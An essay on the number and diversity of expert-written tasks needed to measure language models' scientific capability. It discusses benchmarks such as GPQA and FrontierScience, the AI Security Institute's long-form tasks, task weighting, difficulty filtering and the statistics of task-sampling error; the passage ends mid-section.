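# The number and diversity of expert-written tasks needed to measure the scientific capability of language models

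## What an expert-written science task is

A language model is an AI system that takes in text and produces text, such as answers to questions, programs and plans for experiments. Companies, governments and researchers want to know how much science these systems can do, and they mostly test this by giving them problems to solve. A benchmark is a fixed collection of problems with an agreed scoring method, which lets different people test different models and compare the results. An expert-written task is a problem set by a specialist in the field, who also supplies the answer or a marking scheme. Some of these tasks take a human specialist a few minutes, and others take most of a working day. A benchmark may contain as few as three tasks or as many as several thousand.

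How an evaluator marks an answer depends on its form. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, distinguishes multiple-choice evaluations, in which the model picks from a few answers, from open-ended ones, in which many responses could be correct. A simple program can mark a multiple-choice answer. For an open-ended answer, the specialist writes a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. A human expert could apply the rubric by hand, but testing ten models on a hundred tasks produces a thousand answers. Evaluators therefore often use an autograder, a second language model that scores each answer against the rubric. They then choose a threshold, such as 70% of the rubric points, and report the pass rate, the share of tasks on which the model's answer reaches that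 threshold.

### From short questions to long tasks

In November 2023 David Rein and colleagues released GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), a benchmark of 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry with four possible answers each. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from other fields got only 34% right, despite spending over half an hour per question on average and having free access to the web. Specialists who held or were working towards a PhD in the field got 65%, or 74% excluding questions they later recognised as flawed. Blind guessing gives 25%. Most evaluators now use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

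When GPQA was released, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 39%, compared with an expert baseline of 70%, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025). Two years later, GPT-5.2 scored 92%. By autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page with 96.3%. The *GPQA Diamond* table of 1 September 2026 from Vals AI, an independent model-testing company, has nine models between 93.4% and 95.5%, a spread of four questions out of 198. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new releases.

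Evaluators call a test saturated when the top models score so high that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the standard error of that gap, which is the size of difference that chance alone would typically produce on a test of that length. In Vals AI's GPQA table, the gap is 1.5 percentage points. If we take all 198 questions at face value, the standard error is √[(0.955 × 0.045 + 0.939 × 0.061) / 198], or about 2.3 points, and the gap would have to exceed roughly 4.4 points to be significant at the usual 95% level. The order of the top five therefore carries almost no information. Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 were highly saturated by its index.

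If a saturated benchmark's questions were sound, its scores still show that models have mastered graduate-level multiple-choice science, but working scientists do very little multiple choice. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *FrontierScience* that the format is a poor test of complex, open-ended work, and they built a two-part benchmark to get closer to such work. One part has 100 short-answer problems in the style of the international science olympiads. The other has 60 research tasks, which doctoral candidates, postdoctoral researchers and professors wrote from their own specialities. Each research task should take a researcher at least three to five hours and is graded on a ten-point rubric, with seven points counting as a pass.

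GPT-5.2, which had scored 92% on GPQA, scored 77% on the olympiad problems and 25% on the research tasks. Some of the drop comes from how the team chose the tasks, because it discarded or substantially changed drafts on which OpenAI's own models scored highly. Wang and colleagues also did not test human scientists, so nobody knows how a good chemist would score on chemistry tasks written by other chemists. The results still show that a model can score highly on short questions and poorly on long tasks, a difference that GPQA alone would not reveal.

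Length alone will not keep a test useful, however. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between benchmarks with fixed answers and those with open-ended ones. The most consistent predictors of saturation were a benchmark's age and the size of its test set, with larger sets less saturated. Benchmarks assembled by experts were also less saturated than others of similar age, though the groups differed enough in age to make this finding less certain.

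### The AI Security Institute's long-form task

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its own format for long tasks on 3 December 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes the method, which is meant to measure how much a model helps someone trying to do laboratory work. The most direct evidence comes from an uplift study, which compares people who work with a model against people who work without it, but such studies are too slow and expensive to repeat for every new release. A long-form task is a cheaper substitute in which the model writes a full set of instructions and an autograder marks them against an expert's rubric.

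Their worked example is a harmless request for detailed instructions to engineer a petunia that resists a pesticide without spreading the new trait to other plants. The trick to preventing spread is to put the gene in the DNA of the chloroplasts, the small compartments in plant cells where photosynthesis takes place. A petunia inherits this DNA only from the mother plant, so pollen does not carry the gene. To answer well, the model has to find this route and turn it into a workable plan, with suitable equipment and steps in the right order.

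The request is deliberately broad, as a real user's might be. Pencharz and colleagues expect a good answer to run to more than 3,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), against about 300 for an ordinary short question, and they estimate that a human expert would need several hours to write a perfect one. Each task can be run in nine set-ups, which combine three ways of prompting with three levels of access to information. The model either answers once, revises its answer after a set of standard follow-up questions, or revises it after criticism from a second copy of the same model. It may work from memory, search the web, or read a selection of relevant papers chosen by experts.

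Answers receive a score from 0 to 10, and to reach any level an answer must also meet all the requirements of the levels below it. In the petunia task, an answer earns at least 1 by identifying the enzyme that the pesticide disables and recognising that the resistant version of its gene belongs in the chloroplast DNA. Higher levels require an explanation of how to do this in a laboratory and what to do when something goes wrong. The autograder works up through the levels, stops at the first unmet requirement and returns the last level that the answer fully satisfied.

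The score is meant to reflect the chance that the procedure would work if somebody followed it as written, with 10 meaning near certainty. Answers that score 5 or above count as feasible, and higher scores mean better odds. Answers below 5 lack something essential and would fail without correction. Pencharz and colleagues based the meanings of the scores on the views of a small group of experts, so a score of 6 is a judgement about the odds rather than a measured success rate.

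A single omission can sharply lower an answer's score on a cumulative scale. If two answers omit the same component at level 3, both score 2, even if one is otherwise good enough for an 8 and the other is poor throughout. To tell them apart, the autograder gives a separate partial-credit mark. It treats the requirements from all levels as one list, with each item worth one to four points according to its importance and difficulty, and reports the points earned as a percentage of the maximum. The rubric in *FrontierScience* is more like this second mark because its items are independent and their points are added up, so a 7 out of 10 there means something quite different from a 7 out of 10 on a long-form task.

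An autograder can give the same answer different marks on different runs. The Institute therefore runs the autograder ten times on each answer and reports the median, so that one or two unusual marks do not distort the result.

| Test | Number of tasks | What the model produces | Marking | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | One choice out of four | Comparison with the correct choice | Correct or incorrect |
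| *FrontierScience*, research part | 60 | A worked solution | Independent criteria that add up to 10 points | 7 points |
| Long-form task | "A handful" in December 2024 | Full instructions, more than 3,000 tokens | Cumulative levels from 0 to 10, plus partial credits | Level 5 |

The petunia scores all come from models that are now two years old. In late 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview did best, with 86% of its answers rated feasible by the autograder. A new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came second with 61%. Claude did markedly better when given papers the experts had selected, while o1-preview gained little from outside information. These figures were probably too high even at the time, because human experts rechecked a small sample of the "feasible" answers and marked down more than 70% of them.

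The 86% is the share of good answers among many answers to one request, not a pass rate like the 25% on *FrontierScience*. Each repeat, meaning another run of the same model on the same task, improves the estimate of how reliably o1-preview could plan the engineering of a petunia. Grading an existing answer again makes its score more precise. Neither shows whether o1-preview would have done as well on a different procedure, let alone in a different science.

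Pencharz and colleagues reported that they had developed only "a handful of these tasks" and aimed to "drastically increase the number" to get a more comprehensive picture of scientific capabilities. Adding tasks is hard, they noted, because the autograder came to agree well with the experts only after several rounds of work on the rubric and the grading prompt, and little of that work carried over to the next task. The expert must also list every sound way of solving the problem in advance, because the autograder will give a low score to a valid approach that the rubric leaves out.

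A year later, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) still used this method. It plots results on three long-form biology tasks, which it describes as a representative part of a larger suite. The Institute first saw models produce feasible protocols on these tasks in late 2024, and it has since confirmed in a laboratory that selected protocols work. This confirmation is better evidence for the rubric scores than expert opinion alone. However, the published trend is based on only three tasks, all from one science.

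### The argument for more and more varied tasks

Pencharz and colleagues spend two sentences on the need for more tasks and give comprehensiveness as their only reason. The full case for commissioning many more tasks from many more fields depends on five premises.

1. **Claims about scientific capability range over many kinds of work.** Someone who calls a model a capable scientific assistant is talking about a task universe: all the tasks that the claim covers, whether or not anyone has written them down. Even *FrontierScience* samples only part of it. OpenAI acknowledges that the benchmark does not test whether models can come up with new hypotheses or work with real experimental systems. A narrower claim, for instance about plant engineering alone, would need far fewer tasks.

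2. **A few tasks leave a large error.** Had the Institute's experts picked a different handful from the same universe, the scores would have come out differently. This uncertainty is the task-sampling error, and more repeats on the same tasks do not remove it. How large it is, and how quickly it shrinks as evaluators add tasks, is a matter of arithmetic and data.

3. **Performance differs between fields, so variety matters as well as number.** The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science keeps the two apart: the number of items affects statistical power, while their diversity supports broader inferences. A hundred petunia-like tasks would give a precise score with poor coverage, meaning that they would sample only a small corner of the task universe. On the other hand, if a single underlying ability, a general factor, explained most of the differences between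 models, a set from one field might predict the rest well enough.

4. **Grading can stay sound as tasks multiply.** Every long-form task brings a new rubric, with its own omissions and its own disagreements between autograder and expert. If the mistakes vary from task to task, some of them will cancel out in a larger set. A mistake that the autograder makes in the same direction everywhere will not.

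5. **The gain is worth the cost, compared with the alternatives.** Specialists' time is expensive, and the same money could pay for better rubrics on the existing tasks, for a few much longer projects or for studies with real users. The case for more tasks has to show that they would teach an evaluator more than any of these would.

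## Which scientific work gets turned into tasks

Whether a handful of tasks is too few depends on what they are meant to represent. The claim that a model is good at science covers an enormous range of tasks, which vary by field, activity and type of evidence. Fields include plant biology and plasma physics. Activities include reading papers, forming hypotheses, planning experiments, gathering and analysing data, and writing up the results. The evidence may be text, tables of numbers, images, or live observations of an instrument or a dish of cells. The AI Security Institute's petunia task covers one combination, planning a plant biology experiment from text. Identifying an unknown chemical compound from its spectrum differs on all three dimensions.

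A large task set can still cover this space poorly, because the combinations multiply quickly. LifeSciBench, which covers only the life sciences, has a grid of seven workflows by seven domains, with an average of about 15 tasks per cell. Dividing each of the 49 cells by four types of evidence would produce 196 cells, and a set of 60 tasks would leave at least 136 of them empty. Some combinations make no sense and need no tasks, but many of the others are routine in scientific work.

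Two recent benchmarks cover many subfields but are narrow in other ways. *SciPredict* (2026) has tasks from about thirty subfields of physics, chemistry and biology, ranging from 36 tasks in microbiology to 3 in polymer chemistry, but every task is to predict the outcome of an experiment. *DeltaScience* (2026) has 65 tasks across 35 subfields, and 29 of the tasks span more than one major discipline. Each task can have up to three subfield labels, however, so the count of 35 overstates the coverage. The published counts show that medicinal chemistry appears in 17 tasks and analytical chemistry in only one, so any conclusion about analytical chemistry would rest on a single problem.

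### Construct validity

Psychologists call the ability that a test aims to measure a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about that ability. They developed the idea for tests of things like personality, which nobody can observe directly and compare with the test result. Scientific capability is a construct in the same sense.

The American psychologist Samuel Messick described two general threats to construct validity. Underrepresentation means that a test leaves out important parts of the ability. A driving test with no traffic would have this fault, and so does a science test with no data analysis. Irrelevant difficulty means that people lose points for reasons that have nothing to do with the ability, as when a mathematics question is so badly worded that good mathematicians misread it. (Messick also recognised irrelevant easiness, for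 which the obvious example in AI is a model that saw the answers during training.)

A sample chemistry problem from *FrontierScience* asks for the structures of five compounds in text, although a chemist would normally draw them. This format can add irrelevant difficulty, because a model that has worked out the chemistry but makes a mistake in the notation could lose the point. Adding tasks from empty parts of the task universe reduces underrepresentation, but it doesn't reduce irrelevant difficulty if every new task has the same awkward format. The larger set would then give a more precise score that still partly measures skill with the format.

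*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on how often benchmark builders deal with these threats. The review started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of those. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the rest and kept 445 articles that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. For each one, they recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, where its tasks came from, how it was scored and what its builders concluded.

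Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 17.1% drew any of their tasks at random from a defined task space, and 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get. Just over half offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

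These percentages are less precise than their decimal places suggest. When two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covers language-model benchmarks of every kind, not just scientific ones, and excludes those that companies release without formal peer review, including some of the most influential science tests. Still, only very large errors could turn 17% into a majority. Random sampling from a stated task space is rare, and Bean and colleagues argue that a small set with good sampling can have higher construct validity than a larger one without it.

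### How much each kind of work should count

An evaluator with tasks in every cell still has to decide how much each cell counts towards the total. A plain average over tasks weights each cell by its number of tasks, which in *SciPredict* makes microbiology count twelve times as much as polymer chemistry. Few scientists would defend that ratio. The main alternatives are to weight tasks by how often scientists do them, how much they contribute to science, or how much harm a capable model could do with them.

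Frequency looks like the easiest of these to measure, because AI companies can count what scientists ask for. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists who had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Reading and learning accounted for 28% and writing and communication for 27%, according to *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study by 智东西. To protect privacy, OpenAI had software sort the messages by activity, and the researchers saw only the categories.

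A benchmark weighted this way would consist mostly of literature summaries and draft paragraphs. Its contents would also depend on which company's logs supplied the weights. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, studied about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) reports that data analysis and modelling accounted for 42% of the scientific interactions and research communication for only 14%. Some of the difference between companies may come from different categories or users, but tests built from their logs would still be very different.

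A deeper problem with these logs is that they record how often scientists use AI for an activity, which can differ greatly from how often they do the activity or how much it matters. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions, and the company also surveyed 528 scientists on which activities matter most to their results. The table gives the figures reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool.

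| Activity | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions | Estimated share of researchers' time | Rank for importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forming ideas and hypotheses | 4.2% | 2.1% | 7.1% | 1 |
| Gathering data | 11.5% | 11.9% | 28.6% | 2 |
| Analysing data | 33.7% | 48.1% | 27.6% | 3 or lower |

The activity that scientists ranked as most important rarely appears in the logs. Anthropic suggested that gathering data often involves physical work that a chatbot cannot do. It also suggested that scientists may develop ideas during sessions that the software classifies as something else, and that some prefer to come up with their own ideas or think current models are poor at generating them. The ranking is also biased, since most respondents were active AI users in the life and health sciences.

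Message counts can also inflate an activity's share of the log if it needs more back-and-forth, because each follow-up counts as another message. In the ChatGPT study, scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes after 38% of writing requests, according to 智东西.

Use-based weights are partly circular, which is their worst flaw in a test of capability. Scientists use models more for the work that models do well. On Claude, the top fifth of tasks by capability rating appeared about twice as often as the time researchers spend on them would predict, and on Claude Code four times as often. If evaluators weight a benchmark by use, the work that models do badly counts for little because they do it badly.

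The choice of weights can change a model's score substantially. Suppose a model fails every data-gathering task and passes 80% of the others. If tasks are weighted by Claude sessions, the others make up 88.5% of the total, and the model scores 71%. If tasks are weighted by researchers' time, the others make up 71.4%, and the same answers score 57%, which is 14 points lower.

Weighting by value would suit a claim about scientific progress better, but nobody has a good measure of value. A ranking that puts hypotheses ahead of data doesn't show how much more they are worth. The value of one activity also depends on the state of the others. Liao and colleagues point out that faster work on some tasks may do little for progress if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. The scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues already report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Such a backlog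 makes one more good idea worth less to a laboratory than it was before, so fixed weights would soon be out of date.

Tasks can also be weighted by risk. A government body worried about misuse may give the most weight to a laboratory procedure that very few scientists carry out, if a model that explained it well could help someone cause serious harm. Reading, writing and most of physics would then count for almost nothing. This is a legitimate way to design a test, and it leaves far fewer tasks to sample from, but the score would not measure how useful the model is to scientists in general.

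No set of weights is right for all three purposes. An evaluator can avoid choosing weights by publishing a separate score for each cell, so that readers can apply their own. Bean and colleagues recommend something similar when an ability has several components. This is demanding, because each cell then needs enough tasks for a meaningful score.

### How FrontierScience chose its tasks

Choosing weights for tasks deliberately matters only if the tasks exist, and that depends on how people produce them. *FrontierScience* is a useful case because Wang and colleagues describe their process, which narrowed the set of tasks at every stage, in unusual detail.

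The benchmark's tasks depended first on who was chosen to write them. For the olympiad part, OpenAI worked with 42 former medalists and national team coaches, who had won 108 medals between them. For the research part, it worked with 45 scientists who covered a broad range of specialities within each science, from astrophysics and nanotechnology to immunology and catalysis. But the recruits came from physics, chemistry and biology, and did not include geologists, engineers or clinicians, who would have written other tasks.

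The writers then had to follow rules on difficulty, and every problem had to be new, which reduces the chance that it appeared in a model's training data. At least one other specialist reviewed each olympiad problem, and at least two reviewed each research problem. If the writer and a reviewer could not agree, the team dropped the question. This is sensible, since a question with a disputed answer makes a poor test item, but it also excludes a normal part of research, in which competent people disagree about the same evidence.

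After this, the team had over 500 olympiad questions and over 200 research questions left. Experts reviewed them once more and selected 100 olympiad and 60 research questions for publication as a "gold set". They chose questions for meeting the guidelines rather than for representing science as a whole. OpenAI keeps the other questions private so that it can check whether future models do suspiciously well on the published ones.

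The need for easily checked answers particularly affected the olympiad part. Each physics and chemistry answer had to be a single number or algebraic expression, and each biology answer a short phrase that a grader could match. Such answers are easier to get in physics and chemistry than in biology, so the olympiad set has more questions from those two subjects. The research part, which uses rubrics instead of short answers, has 20 questions from each science. Models did best in chemistry and worst in biology on the olympiad questions, so the imbalance probably raised the overall score. The effect was likely small, because Wang and colleagues found broadly similar results across subjects.

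Rubrics only partly remove this restriction, because a specialist can write one only if they can describe in advance what a good answer contains. Aiken et al. (2026) observe that many research tasks have no answer key for checking an AI's output. One example is deciding which of five promising projects deserves the next three years of work, since the answer may not be clear until somebody has done that work.

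*FrontierScience* is also entirely text, so a model never has to read a blurry gel image, notice that an instrument has drifted or discover that a reagent has degraded. Laboratory work is expensive to set up and slow to grade, so benchmarks tend to leave it out for reasons unrelated to its importance. *Into the Unknown*, for instance, covers only computational work. Yet Codreanu and colleagues find that bottlenecks are now building up in physical experiments and in checking results.

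### What selection by difficulty does to the scores

The team filtered out research drafts on which OpenAI's own models did well, and it required changes to any olympiad question that a model answered correctly. This selection affects how to read GPT-5.2's scores of 77% on the olympiad part and 25% on the research part.

Filtering out problems that an existing model solves can lower a newer model's absolute score. Suppose specialists write 100 problems, an existing model solves 60, and the team discards those 60. A newer model then solves 10 of the remaining 40, for a published score of 25%. If the newer model can also solve the 60 discarded problems, it would have scored 70% on the original 100. Both figures are correct, but only the 70% describes the work the specialists originally had in mind. To convert one figure into the other, a reader would need to know how many drafts the filter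 removed or changed and how the newer model does on them.

GPT-5.2 passed 25% of a set with few of the problems that earlier models solved easily, so the score does not mean that it could handle a quarter of the problems that arise in research. The score also depended on how long the model was allowed to reason. At a lower setting, GPT-5.2 scored 18% on the research part and 67.5% on the olympiad part.

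The filter also keeps problems that the model failed by chance. If a model solves a problem half the time and the team tests the model on it once, the problem has an even chance of staying in the set. On the next run, the model will solve about half of the remaining problems of this kind. An unchanged model can therefore score well above zero on a set that excludes everything it solved the first time, and someone who saw only the two results might mistake this for progress.

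Discarding the problems that one model solves also biases comparisons between developers. Suppose two equally good models, A and B, each solve 60 of the original 100 problems, with 45 in common. If the team discards everything A solved, 40 problems remain, including the 15 that only B solved. If both models solve the same problems when rerun, A scores zero and B scores 37.5%. This gap arises only because the team used A as the filter instead of B.

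The real case is milder, because OpenAI filtered the questions with internal models, and the newer models it later tested had presumably lost some of their predecessors' weaknesses. Wang and colleagues still expect the benchmark to be biased against the models used for filtering. On the olympiad part, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76%, one point behind GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.2 shares weaknesses with the filtering models, its lead would have been somewhat larger on a neutral set of questions, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much. The bias could also affect comparisons between OpenAI's own models. GPT-5 beat its successor GPT-5.1 on the research part and tied with GPT-5.2, which surprised the team. The filtering models may have resembled some of these models more than others, but chance could also explain the result, since this part has only 60 questions.

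There is still a good argument for filtering out easy problems. Without filtering, a new benchmark may be close to saturation at release, and the specialists will have wasted many hours. A filtered set leaves room for improvement, and if a later model scores 60% where an earlier one scored 25%, it has clearly become better at something. A developer can track the progress of its own models this way, as long as it does not treat the score as their success rate on ordinary research. To make comparisons between companies fairer, a team could filter with models from several of them, or keep the easy problems and report results on them separately.

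Filtering tasks by difficulty favours work that models do badly, while weighting them by use favours work that models do well. Adding more tasks from the same process corrects neither bias. If OpenAI had published all of its 700-odd questions, the score would have been more precise, but it would still have measured performance only on hard, text-only problems in three sciences, all with agreed answers.

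### Sampling without a complete list

A sceptic could accept all this and still conclude that no task set can be representative, whatever its size. Evaluators have no list of scientific work to sample from at random, as pollsters do with a register of voters, and new methods keep adding to the work such a list would have to cover. On this view, spending money on a larger task set mostly creates false confidence.

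The premise is largely correct, although lists of scientific tasks are getting better. Codreanu and colleagues sorted their data with a new taxonomy from the research group MIT FutureTech. The taxonomy breaks scientific work into tasks across the subfields of OpenAlex, an open index of research publications. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) covers a single field and divides the work of a leading AI company's researchers into six categories and over sixty tasks, because O\*NET, the standard US database of occupations, describes such jobs too vaguely to be useful.

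Sampling tasks from either list would not give a fair sample of scientific work. Epoch AI calls its version a first attempt, asks readers to report missing tasks, and warns that future AI systems might do research in ways that do not resemble the human workflow at all. The way any list divides work into tasks also affects how much each activity counts. Epoch's researchers split a task in two when they thought AI would automate its parts at very different times. That is a reasonable rule, but under a plain average, an activity split into five tasks counts five times as much as one left whole.

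Even an incomplete task list can limit the claims that people make. Epoch AI argues that when a benchmark score rises, a task list lets people see which parts of the job the improvement covers and which it doesn't. Without one, forecasters tend to extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure. A grid that shows no tasks on data gathering is enough to rule out the claim that a model can do science from start to finish, even if other rows are missing.

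I think the limits of this reply lie within the grid's cells. A grid can show that a cell has 20 chemistry tasks, but not that those are the 20 on which two reviewers agreed and OpenAI's models failed. Readers therefore need to know how the tasks were selected as well as where they fall in the grid. With both pieces of information, the *FrontierScience* result supports the narrower claim that in late 2025 the best models passed about a quarter of a set of difficult, self-contained, text-only research problems in physics, chemistry and biology.

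The AI Security Institute's three published long-form tasks test only the planning of laboratory procedures in biology, which may be one of the most important areas for a body concerned with misuse. They don't cover hypothesis formation, data analysis, or any physics or chemistry. If the Institute wants the comprehensive picture of scientific capabilities it described in 2024, ten tasks that each cover a different missing combination of field and skill would add more to that picture than ten more biology protocols would. A single task would still be weak evidence about any one combination.

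## How many tasks a score needs

The more a model's scores vary from one task to the next, the weaker the evidence from a single task. An evaluator can learn most of what they need from one biology protocol if the model does about equally well on all of them, but very little about the rest if it does very well on one and fails the next. Premise 2 of the case for more tasks, that a few tasks leave a large error, is therefore a claim about the size of this variation.

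Educational psychologists measure task-sampling error with generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book. According to *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial for researchers who use language models as raters, the theory is used to estimate how far a score obtained under one set of conditions generalizes to other conditions that the researcher would find equally acceptable. An examiner who reports that a pupil scored 70% in science used particular tasks, on a particular day, with a particular marker, but other tasks, another day and another marker would have been equally acceptable. The theory treats the 70% as one sample from all the possible combinations, and it divides the variation in scores among tasks, occasions, markers and their interactions. Task-sampling error is the part that comes from the choice of tasks.

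### The error in one model's score

Suppose an evaluator gives a model T tasks, runs it R times on each and reports the average score. If the marking adds no error of its own, the squared standard error of that average is:

SE² = (between-task variance) / T + (repeat variance) / (T × R)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The between-task variance measures how much the model's average score over many runs differs from task to task. The repeat variance measures how much its score on the same task changes from run to run. Miller (2024) derives the same split for language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

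The between-task part does not depend on R, so even a thousand repeats of the petunia task would not change the task-sampling error.

Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.30 between tasks and 0.10 between repeats of the same task, and that the evaluator runs every task ten times. With 5 tasks, the squared standard error is 0.09/5 + 0.01/50 = 0.0182, so the standard error is 0.135, or 13.5 percentage points. A 95% margin is usually 1.96 standard errors either way, but estimating the spread from only five task averages raises the multiplier to 2.78 and the margin to about 37 points. The margin is about 8 points with 60 tasks and about 2 points with 750.

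| Number of tasks | Margin with 1 run per task | Margin with 10 runs per task | Margin with unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39 points | 37 points | 37 points |
| 60 | 8 points | 8 points | 8 points |
| 750 | 2 points | 2 points | 2 points |

Ten runs on each of 5 tasks give a margin of error of 37 points, while one run on each of 50 tasks would give 9 points for the same total number of runs. The margin shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks. In this example, a margin of 10 points takes about 38 tasks, and 5 points takes about 140. With three tasks, the number in the AI Security Institute's published trend, the margin would be 75 points, wide enough to include almost any score.

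These figures depend on the assumed spreads. If the standard deviation between tasks were 0.15 instead of 0.30, the margin with five tasks would fall to 19 points.

Repeats help more when each answer either passes or fails. Miller gives the example of a model whose chance of passing is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks. The variance between tasks is then 1/12 and the average variance between repeats of the same task is 1/6, so with one run per task, two-thirds of the total variance comes from luck on that run. A second run cuts the total variance by a third, and four runs cut it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds, the same reduction as tripling the number of tasks. A few repeats are usually worth having, since they take computing time rather than the specialist's time needed to write a new task.

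Real benchmarks show a similar pattern. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analysed results on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the estimated score, and prompt wording accounted for less than 3%. For the same number of calls, asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as asking mainly new questions. The formula predicts a similar ratio of about 1.7, the square root of 3, because asking each question three times leaves a third as many questions.

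However, judges can be a larger source of error than tasks. In a safety benchmark where three language models judged the answers, Messing found that the choice of judge alone accounted for 44% of the variance. Adding judges would have improved that benchmark more than adding questions.

### Error bars for published pass rates

Most published results give a pass rate p and a number of tasks T, but not the spread between tasks. When each task has a single pass-or-fail result, the spread can be estimated from the pass rate alone, because the variance is p(1 − p). The standard error is then √[p(1 − p)/T], known as the binomial formula.

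GPT-5.2 scored 25% on the 60 research tasks in *FrontierScience*. The standard error of that score is √(0.25 × 0.75/60), or 5.6 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 11 points either way. A 25% pass rate on the 20 tasks from a single science would have a margin of about 19 points, so the model's true rate in that subject could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%.

These margins are approximate. The binomial formula overstates the error if a developer averages several runs per task, because the averaged scores vary less than single passes and fails. It understates the error if the tasks come in related groups and a model tends to do well or badly on a whole group.

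The binomial formula fits one large set of real results quite well. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) studied 129 AI systems with public results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-engineering tasks. Qiu repeatedly drew 40 of the 500 tasks at random and recalculated each system's score. The scores had a standard deviation of 7.1 points from draw to draw, which corresponds to a margin of about 14 points. The formula gives 7.9 points for a system that solves half the tasks, and slightly less for stronger or weaker systems.

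The usual method of multiplying a standard error by 1.96 to get a margin also fails for very small sets. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent scores approximately follow a bell curve, and a handful of scores is too few for that. In *Position*, a paper that argues against using this method for small benchmarks, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated test results for models with known true pass rates and counted how often the calculated interval contained the true rate. At 100 questions, a supposed 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and intervals from smaller sets were even less reliable.

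The method fails when a model passes every task or none. If a model passes three tasks out of three, p(1 − p) is zero, so the margin is zero, as though three tasks had proved that the model would pass every other task. Bootstrapping, which estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the observed results, has the same problem, because resampling three passes always gives three passes.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which uses an adjusted formula and always stays between 0 and 100%. For three passes out of three, the Wilson interval runs from 44% to 100%. For 15 passes out of 60, it runs from 16% to 37%, close to the 14% to 36% from the simpler formula. The choice of formula therefore matters much more for three tasks than for 60.

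### Comparing two models on the same tasks

An evaluator often needs to know only whether one model is better than another, and this can take fewer tasks than measuring how capable either model is. When both models attempt the same tasks, an unusually hard task lowers both scores, so it has little effect on the difference between them.

When two models are tested on the same tasks, comparing them takes fewer tasks if the same ones tend to be hard for both. Let ρ be the correlation between the models' average scores on each task, and suppose that both models have the same between-task variance. The between-task variance of the difference in their scores is then 2(1 − ρ) times that of a single model. Any positive correlation therefore makes the comparison more precise than it would be with a separate set of tasks for each model. Ignoring noise from repeated runs, the difference is measured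 more precisely than either model's own score only if ρ is above 0.5.

With the spreads from the earlier example and a correlation of 0.9 between the two models' task scores, 60 tasks would measure the difference between the models to within 4 points and each model's score to within 8. About 15 tasks would be enough to measure the difference to within 8 points. If the correlation were only 0.2, 60 tasks would measure the difference to within about 10 points, a wider margin than for either score.

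Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions that a comparison needs. In a worked example, Miller calculates that an evaluator needs 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The example assumes a correlation of 0.5, but Miller mistakenly enters the variance for a correlation of one-third. With a correlation of 0.5, the answer is about 727.

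Larger differences take far fewer questions to detect. Under the corrected assumptions, and with enough repeats to average out random variation between runs, 66 questions would detect a 10-point difference and 17 a 20-point difference. Detecting a true difference of one point, the size of the gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the olympiad part of *FrontierScience*, would take more than 6,500 questions.

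A comparison on three tasks is still weak. If two models were equally good overall and ties were impossible, the newer one would beat the older one on all three tasks one time in eight by chance. The AI Security Institute's trend is more convincing than a single comparison because it covers many models over a longer period, but every point on it depends on the same three tasks.

### What tests of schoolchildren and soldiers found

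The assumed spread of 0.30 matters a lot, so it would be useful to know how widely performance varies across practical science tasks. Some of the most careful evidence comes from studies of children. Around 1990, several American states were trying practical tests as an alternative to multiple choice, and researchers worried that markers would disagree about such complex work.

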